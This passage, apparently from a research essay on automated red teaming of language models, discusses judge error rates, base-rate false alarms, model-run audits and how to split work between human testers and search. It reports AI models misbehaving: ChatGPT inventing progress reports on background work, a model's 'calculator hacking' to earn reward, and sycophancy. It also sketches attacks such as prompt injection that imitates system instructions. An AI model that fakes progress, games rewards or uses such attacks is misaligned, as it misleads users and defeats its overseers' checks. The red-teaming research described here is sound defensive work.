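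However, finer scores can be less reliable. Maple and colleagues give each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help with it. When nine people rated the same 40 responses, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response broke the rules, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two underlying ratings. Forty responses is a small sample, but the difference is large. The finer ratings give a search more guidance, but a larger share of it may be noise.

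A search can also raise its score without getting closer to a real failure. Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacker had to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task, and its score depended on how likely the model was to produce that phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase in the prompt, which raised the score by making the phrase more likely but did not test how well StruQ separates instructions from data.

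StruQ did turn out to be weak, since the attacker eventually succeeded in every case the team tested, often by imitating system instructions. But the high scores from repetition weren't evidence of that weakness, so a team that looked only at the scores could have been right about StruQ without valid evidence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure they didn't exploit the scoring.

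Contestants in the competition could appeal to human judges, which was an easy way to correct rulings that wrongly marked an attack as a failure. Appeals were unlikely to correct false successes, because contestants had no reason to report them.

### How often automated judges are wrong

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The two error rates to look for are the share of harmless responses it flags and the share of harmful ones it misses. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take audio input, gives the counts needed to calculate both. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but this appears to be a share of all 270 responses checked, most of which were harmful. As a share of the harmless responses, it is about 13%.

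| Source | Responses with human labels | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 859 | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | about 13% |

These rates depend heavily on which responses people labelled. Maple and colleagues' judge flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses in the labelled sample. In the full benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests, even though those totals include harmful responses. The labelled sample was probably harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because it contained fewer plain refusals.

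Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini raised fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often overall. Changing the judge could therefore change which attack appears to work best. A judge can also fail to score a whole type of attack properly, which is why Maple and colleagues left one of their 12 attacks out of the results.

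People also disagree with each other about what counts as a failure. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) compared a judge based on GPT-5 mini with two human annotators on 288 responses. The judge agreed with one annotator 82.3% of the time and the other 81.2%, but the annotators agreed with each other only 76.0% of the time. This suggests that many of the responses were borderline, and that the team would need a clearer rule before it could measure anyone's accuracy well. The judge's higher agreement rates don't show that it is more accurate than a person.

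*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most worrying results. The study attacked four open models, used one judge to pick out apparently harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on an evenly balanced subset.

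That is a harder test than usual, because another judge had already flagged every response in it. It leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a search's output and that almost any judge gets right. The coin-flip comparison is therefore too harsh for judges in general, but it may be about right for a search's list of apparent successes, which contains only flagged responses. GPTFuzzer's judge, which matched human labels 96% of the time on responses like those it was trained on, was never tested this way.

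### When most of the alarms are false

Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose a search makes 10,000 attempts and 10 cause a real failure. The judge catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless responses, which is about 200. Of the roughly 210 alarms, about 95% are false.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

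where *π* is the share of attempts that cause a real failure, *r* is the share of real failures the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless responses it flags. If the same judge worked on a weaker model with 1,000 real failures in 10,000 attempts, only about 15% of its alarms would be false. A judge that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be nearly useless on a safer one, although nothing about the judge has changed.

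A team can't easily correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms. In the example, the judge flags about 2.1% of responses. If its true false-positive rate is 2%, there are about 10 real failures. If the rate is 1.9%, there are about 20, and if it is 2.1%, there may be none. Measuring a 2% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 20,000 harmless responses labelled by hand, twice as many as the search produced.

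At two minutes each, reading the 210 responses the judge flagged takes seven hours, while reading all 10,000 would take more than 300. But reading only the flagged responses won't find failures the judge missed. If it missed two, a random check of 500 unflagged responses would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

A second judge would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same 2% false-alarm rate, it would cut 200 false alarms to about four. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 100 false alarms would remain.

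Automated search makes the judge's mistakes a bigger problem in two ways. First, each attempt is another chance for a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after a correction for false alarms it had the lowest success rate. Second, a search with a seed pool keeps its apparent successes and mutates them, so one false alarm can lead to hundreds of variants that trigger the same mistake.

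### Models that propose goals and scoring rules

Defining failures may not remain a human job. A language model can suggest possible failures, write a test for each, and read far more conversations than any team of people.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) divides red teaming into issues, examples of those issues, and attacks that produce them. If the issue is illicit advice, GPT-4 Turbo can brainstorm examples, such as how to steal a car. Beutel and colleagues then reward an attacker for producing each example, using automatically generated scoring rules. This automates much of the judging, but a person still chose the issue, illicit advice, from concerns people already had.

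Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gave models a more open task. Without being told which faults to expect, the models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have meant only some cells. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour.

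This is good evidence that models can find failures nobody was specifically testing for. Most of the published examples still broke broad rules that people wrote in the Model Spec, such as being honest and asking when a request is unclear. The models recognised unexpected ways of breaking these rules, so one general rule may cover many failures that its author never imagined.

Sheahan had models rate severity from 0 to 7 and compared their ratings with labels from human experts. GPT-5 came closer to the experts than the older o3 and o1, so this kind of auditing is likely to keep improving. But problems were more common in the test set than in normal traffic, which makes false alarms look less common than they would be in practice.

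An audit that starts by looking for users whose moods worsen might also miss a failure that people enjoy, at least until it harms them. In the sycophancy case, for example, users in the trial seemed to like the faulty model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues look for failures without relying on users' reactions to the new model. They take the openings of real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next response, and run an automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind that interests them, they write a fixed grading prompt, which a model uses to count how often the behaviour occurs. They report that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1's release. This was a new way for the model to earn reward without doing what its developers intended. The researchers already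 knew about the behaviour when they tested the audit, so a fresh discovery would be stronger evidence.

Their figures also show how accurate a narrow grader can be. After GPT-5.4's release, the grader flagged calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. Even if every flag was wrong, its false-positive rate was under 0.04%. A grader with a 2% false-positive rate would have flagged about 2,000 turns. However, nobody was trying to fool the grader in this ordinary traffic, whereas an attacker in a jailbreak search effectively is.

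Models can therefore do much of the noticing and counting, but somebody still has to decide which behaviours are unacceptable. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue. The user was annoyed, and Sheahan classes the conversation as a borderline breach of the Model Spec. A model can find every conversation like that one, but whether they count as failures depends on how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave.

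## Dividing the work between people and search

One job for people in an automated search is deciding what counts as a failure. Software researchers have also built fuzzers that use human help during the search, and measured how much difference it made.

### Asking people when a fuzzer stalls

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find and fix software vulnerabilities without human help. Some of these systems later competed against human teams. They did badly on programs whose logic they couldn't analyse, but surprisingly well when people suggested inputs. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) built a system based on this observation.

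HaCRS extends Mechanical Phish, one of the contest entrants. Mechanical Phish runs the fuzzer AFL from a single seed, the word "fuzz". When AFL stalls, a tool called Driller uses symbolic execution, which works out from the program's conditions what input would take a branch that AFL has missed. HaCRS can also send the program to a person and ask for an input that makes it do something new. The person sees a short description of the program, logs of earlier sessions, and a list of messages that the program can print but hasn't yet. AFL then mutates whatever the person typed.

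The helpers were five computer science undergraduates and just over 300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who needed no knowledge of computer science. The researchers tested HaCRS on 85 contest programs that a person could operate by typing.

| Set-up | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code covered |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 47% |
| AFL alone | 28 | 43% |
| AFL and Driller | 36 | 45% |
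| AFL and people | 48 | 52% |
| AFL, Driller and people | 56 | 53% |

People alone typically covered slightly more code than AFL, but they crashed only one program, and a student caused that crash. Their inputs became valuable once AFL could mutate them. For example, the workers typed ordinary sums into a calculator program. AFL started from those sums and crashed the program within an hour by adding a symbol nobody had tried. An hour of fuzzing from automatically generated seeds produced no crash.

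Adding people raised the number of programs crashed by 20, with or without Driller, and adding Driller raised it by eight, with or without people. Their contributions probably overlapped very little, although the totals don't show which programs each set-up crashed. People did best on programs with an everyday purpose. For example, a pizza-ordering program requires the user to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. People covered 52% of its code, compared with 19% for the automated tools.

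Shoshitaishvili and colleagues paid the Mechanical Turk workers about $2,000 across all their experiments, or about $100 for each extra program crashed. The total excludes the researchers' time, and nobody tested what $2,000 of extra computing would have found. The word "fuzz" is also a very poor seed to compare people's inputs with. Today a language model could read the pizza menu and order from it. HaCRS is therefore good evidence that seeds reflecting what a program is for help a stalled search, but weak evidence that a person still has to write them.

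### Showing a fuzzer its progress

In *Ijon* (2020), by Aschermann and colleagues, the analyst adds a short annotation to the program's code, usually one line, rather than supplying inputs. The fuzzer uses the annotation to detect when it is making progress.

*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a maze. A fuzzer soon finds inputs that move the player in every direction. After that, its coverage looks the same whether the player is at the start or one step from the goal. One added line of code can report the player's coordinates, so the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new square. IJON improved the search's feedback in this way, rather than its starting points as HaCRS did.

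Aschermann and colleagues tried this on the game Super Mario Bros., where the fuzzer has to find a sequence of button presses that finishes a level. Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, in *SandPuppy*, list the results for 32 levels with three runs each. AFL finished four levels at least once on its own and 28 with the human annotations.

Later tools have largely automated this kind of help. SandPuppy records how a program's variables change during a first round of fuzzing, then picks out those that behave like counters, positions or message types. It found every variable that IJON's experts had marked in the programs its developers compared, and it finished 30 of the 32 levels. Vadayath and colleagues pasted the game's code into GPT-4.1 and asked for annotations. In three eight-hour trials on each of 28 levels, the human and model annotations led to solutions on the same 18 levels. Runs with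 the model's annotations took about 4% less time on average, but they took about a third as long on one level and more than four times as long on another.

The annotations were much less useful for finding ordinary bugs. On Magma, a standard collection of programs with known bugs, model-written annotations sped up the discovery of 16 bugs and slowed down 18. Human annotations did no better. In one case, the fuzzer had reached the faulty code 4 million times when it triggered the bug, and the annotation drew it back almost 60 million more times by the end of the day, although there was nothing left to find there.

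A hint like this probably works best when an analyst knows where the search is stuck and what progress would look like. Analysts know both when the goal is to finish a game level, but rarely when it is to find an unknown bug.

For a jailbreak search, the equivalent of an annotation is a judge that gives credit for milestones. In a prompt injection test, the agent's milestones might be reading the planted email, mentioning its instruction, and starting to carry it out before asking the user to confirm. Better feedback made a large difference in the NeuronFuzz experiments, but a milestone that doesn't lead to a successful attack could waste a search's budget, as the annotation on the Magma bug did. In *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, RUB-SysSec, which publishes IJON's code, describes the sensible precaution of running the annotated fuzzer beside ordinary ones, which pick up its solutions and ignore the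 steps in between. A red team could do the same by running one search with milestones and one without, and sharing only complete successes between them.

### How red teams work in practice

Many red teams rely less on automated tools than the research suggests. For the main study in *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One tester at a social media company said that a person still had to judge some content.

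The sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and more than half of the testers had under a year's experience. The tools they rejected are also older than today's. The study is useful mainly as a reminder that a tool can do well on a benchmark and still not fit a team's product.

Some of the testers had their own ways of combining human and automated work. One needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one into many variants. His whole team adopted the method. A researcher thought human experts would have to supply the first examples in any field without data or templates, a situation he called a "cold-start".

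Other problems arose whether people or programs searched for attacks. Red teaming usually began after developers had built the product. One tester's boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win, so a more productive search would have done little to help that team.

Companies can also get human-written attacks from outsiders by funding competitions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on a prompt injection competition that began in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. If contestants produced 8,648 successful attacks, as in the earlier competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the prizes would come to about $35 per success, compared with under $5 in that competition.

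Good human attackers may be getting harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's community of about 15,000 hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson said keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work. The new platform has beginners' challenges, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice.

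A contest like this is a good source of attacks but is unlikely to produce new definitions of failure, because the organisers write the scenarios. A sponsor that wants human-written seeds would also need to know how much contestants used language models.

### A division of labour, step by step

*Orion* (2025) reports that people on fuzzing teams choose the target, write the code that feeds it inputs, design the seeds and sort the crashes, and that only the fuzzing itself is largely automated. Language models can now help with all of these jobs, so a red team has more choice about which ones to leave to people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes sorting audit tasks into those to automate, those where AI assists a person, and those to reserve for people. It also notes that there is less research on AI that assists human testers than on AI that replaces them.

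People should start by defining the failures, with models suggesting candidates. GPT-4o's voice imitation and sycophancy are evidence that existing tests can miss important behaviour. A narrow definition can also waste human effort. One expert interviewed by Ren and colleagues received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A harmful answer that avoided every term would have passed. We lack a count of how many new kinds of failure people find compared with a good automated audit of the same model.

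People should then supply a small, varied set of seeds. In experiments with software fuzzers and GPTFuzzer, small pools of well-chosen seeds usually did better than full collections. Some seeds should come from outsiders. One interviewee said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for bugs in predictable places. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that automated methods also tend not to consider who is behind an attack, which a varied group of testers could help to correct. There is a large gap in the evidence for this step. A fair test would run the same search from human seeds and from model-written ones, but none of the jailbreak experiments with GPTFuzzer, Papillon and NeuronFuzz made that comparison.

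The search should vary and combine the attacks people write. The clearest evidence is from HaCRS, where people's inputs caused almost no crashes until AFL mutated them. Mulla and colleagues recommend the same split for language models. In one of their examples, a script failed 613 times to get the contents of a hidden database table, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the table's name. Few people would have kept going that long. On another challenge, a person got the secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a riddle. These are two hand-picked cases, and Mulla and colleagues didn't test their recommendation by assigning people to different ways of working. *PersonaTeaming* reports more effective red teaming when people interacted with its automated attack generator, which suggests that people should be able to steer the search as well as start it.

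People should next review a sample of the results and check how a model has grouped them. The sample should include some responses that the judge didn't flag, so the team can learn what the judge misses. People should also check by hand every kind of attack that appears only once, because estimates of how many kinds remain to be found depend heavily on those. One reason to keep the sample small is that testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues described reviewing violent or pornographic output as mentally exhausting, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. There is plenty of evidence that judges make mistakes, but much less on whether people group jailbreaks more accurately than models do.

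When new kinds of attack become rare, the team should ask for new seeds. HaCRS brought people in at this point, and in AutoDAN-Turbo human strategies helped more after a stall than at the start. Neither experiment shows that the help worked because it came late. In the HaCRS experiment, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues didn't compare early help with late help, and on the two programs where they started a new AFL run from people's inputs, AFL found the bug within an hour. AutoDAN-Turbo's search may have had more attempts when the human strategies came after the stall. The team should also try a fresh run and a different attacker model before paying an expert, since either might restart the search more cheaply.

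The request should list the tactics that the search has already covered. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues found that when the interface gave people extra guidance, including a list of messages that no one had yet made the program print, they contributed about twice as many useful inputs on programs with an everyday purpose and nearly three times as many on others. A list of covered tactics might help red teamers in a similar way. One manager in the interviews used a cruder rule, telling testers to skip any strategy already documented online on the assumption that the engineers had fixed it. That assumption is risky, because NeuronFuzz got old templates to work on new models with small edits. But the search can make those edits, so the team can still leave documented tactics to it.

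### When to pay for human seeds

A team can compare people and search by what each new kind of attack costs. If a success costs *c* and a share *u* of successes are of a new kind, each new kind costs *c*/*u* on average. For the search, a discovery-rate estimate can supply *u*. For people, *u* is the share of their successes that are not yet on the team's list. These prices are invented:

| Source | Cost per success | Share that are new kinds | Cost per new kind |
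|---|---|---|---|
| Search, early on | $2 | 6% | $33 |
| Search, near its plateau | $2 | 0.2% | $1,000 |
| People | $150 | 25% | $600 |

At first, the search is far cheaper per new kind of attack, even though people's successes are four times as likely to be new. The costs are equal when only 0.33% of the search's successes, or one in 300, are new kinds. Below that rate, human work is cheaper.

The cost of reviewing results moves this break-even point a lot. If someone paid $60 an hour spends two minutes reading each success, review adds $2 per success. That doubles the search's cost per success to $4 but barely changes the cost per success for people, so people become the better purchase at 0.67%.

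The rate is uncertain. A rate of 0.2% might come from 1,000 successes in which two kinds appeared once each. If a labeller had wrongly merged two other one-off kinds with common ones, the corrected rate would be 0.4% and a new kind would cost $500, slightly less than from people. The team would lose little by choosing wrongly, because the two prices are close. Treating 25% as fixed would be a bigger mistake, because people will repeat more of what is on the list as it grows. At 10%, each new kind from them would cost $1,500.

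A search can also build on a human attack, which the example has so far counted as a single find. Suppose that each time a person finds a new kind of attack, the search uses it to find three more for another $120. The team then gets four new kinds for $720, or $180 each. At that price, the team should start paying people when the search's own rate falls to about 1.1%, well before the plateau.

The team should credit the human seed only with finds that depended on it. If a seed written by a language model leads to two new kinds for the same $120, the team should get those first, at $60 each. The human seed then adds two more kinds for an extra $600, or $300 each. That is still much cheaper than continuing a stalled search at $1,000, but more than the earlier figure of $180.

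A real team would also weight each kind of attack by how much harm it could do. An attack that makes an agent leak customer records may matter more than dozens that make a chatbot swear.

### How much to automate

A company that repeatedly tests the same kind of model has good reasons to spend nearly all its budget on search. A model changes throughout training, and no group of people could attack every version. OpenAI trained GPT-Red in competition with the models it attacked, which would have been impossible with human attackers alone. An automated search can also run again on every release and adapt to new defences, while a stored human attack does not change.

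Such tests are also getting easier to set up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, runs the attacks and organises the results, so that people can concentrate on strategy. It reached an attack success rate of about 85% on Meta's Llama Scout. This suggests that the agent is convenient more than original, because its main attack was TAP, a published method, and Llama Scout is an old model.

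The history of IJON strengthens the argument, because experts first wrote its annotations, and a program and a language model later matched the experts on the same game. Human red teaming could follow the same path. But AIJon automated only the writing of annotations, and it still relies on a person or another tool to identify which parts of a program deserve attention.

That choice is hardest with an unfamiliar product. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot. Psychologists had helped design it, but users grew impatient or confused when it gave them the long questionnaires that clinics use. Another, who worked on a product for schoolchildren, wanted to test for misleading answers that his team wouldn't normally call harmful. Someone who knows the users has to point out problems like these before a search can target them.

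New languages are a similar case. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that some testing needs people who know particular languages or regional politics. If the attacker model and the judge are both weak in a language, the attacker may write poor attacks and the judge may miss the ones that work. This is a plausible reason to hire native speakers, though experiments comparing them with current models would make it much stronger.

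The plateau rule also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that skilled people will be available when the search stalls. If Fredrikson is right that attackers drift away unless someone keeps them engaged, a company that calls on them once a year may find few left. So some steady human work is worth paying for, even in months when search is cheaper.

Several findings could change how teams divide the work. If model-written seeds led a search to as many new kinds of attack as human-written ones did, teams could use people mainly to define failures and check results. Checking may get harder, though, since OpenAI warned that people will need more and more knowledge to judge the output of stronger models. Failures that appear after release would be the most direct evidence of whether the division is working. If most of them are kinds that were missing from the company's list, the company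 should spend more on people who think differently from its current testers.
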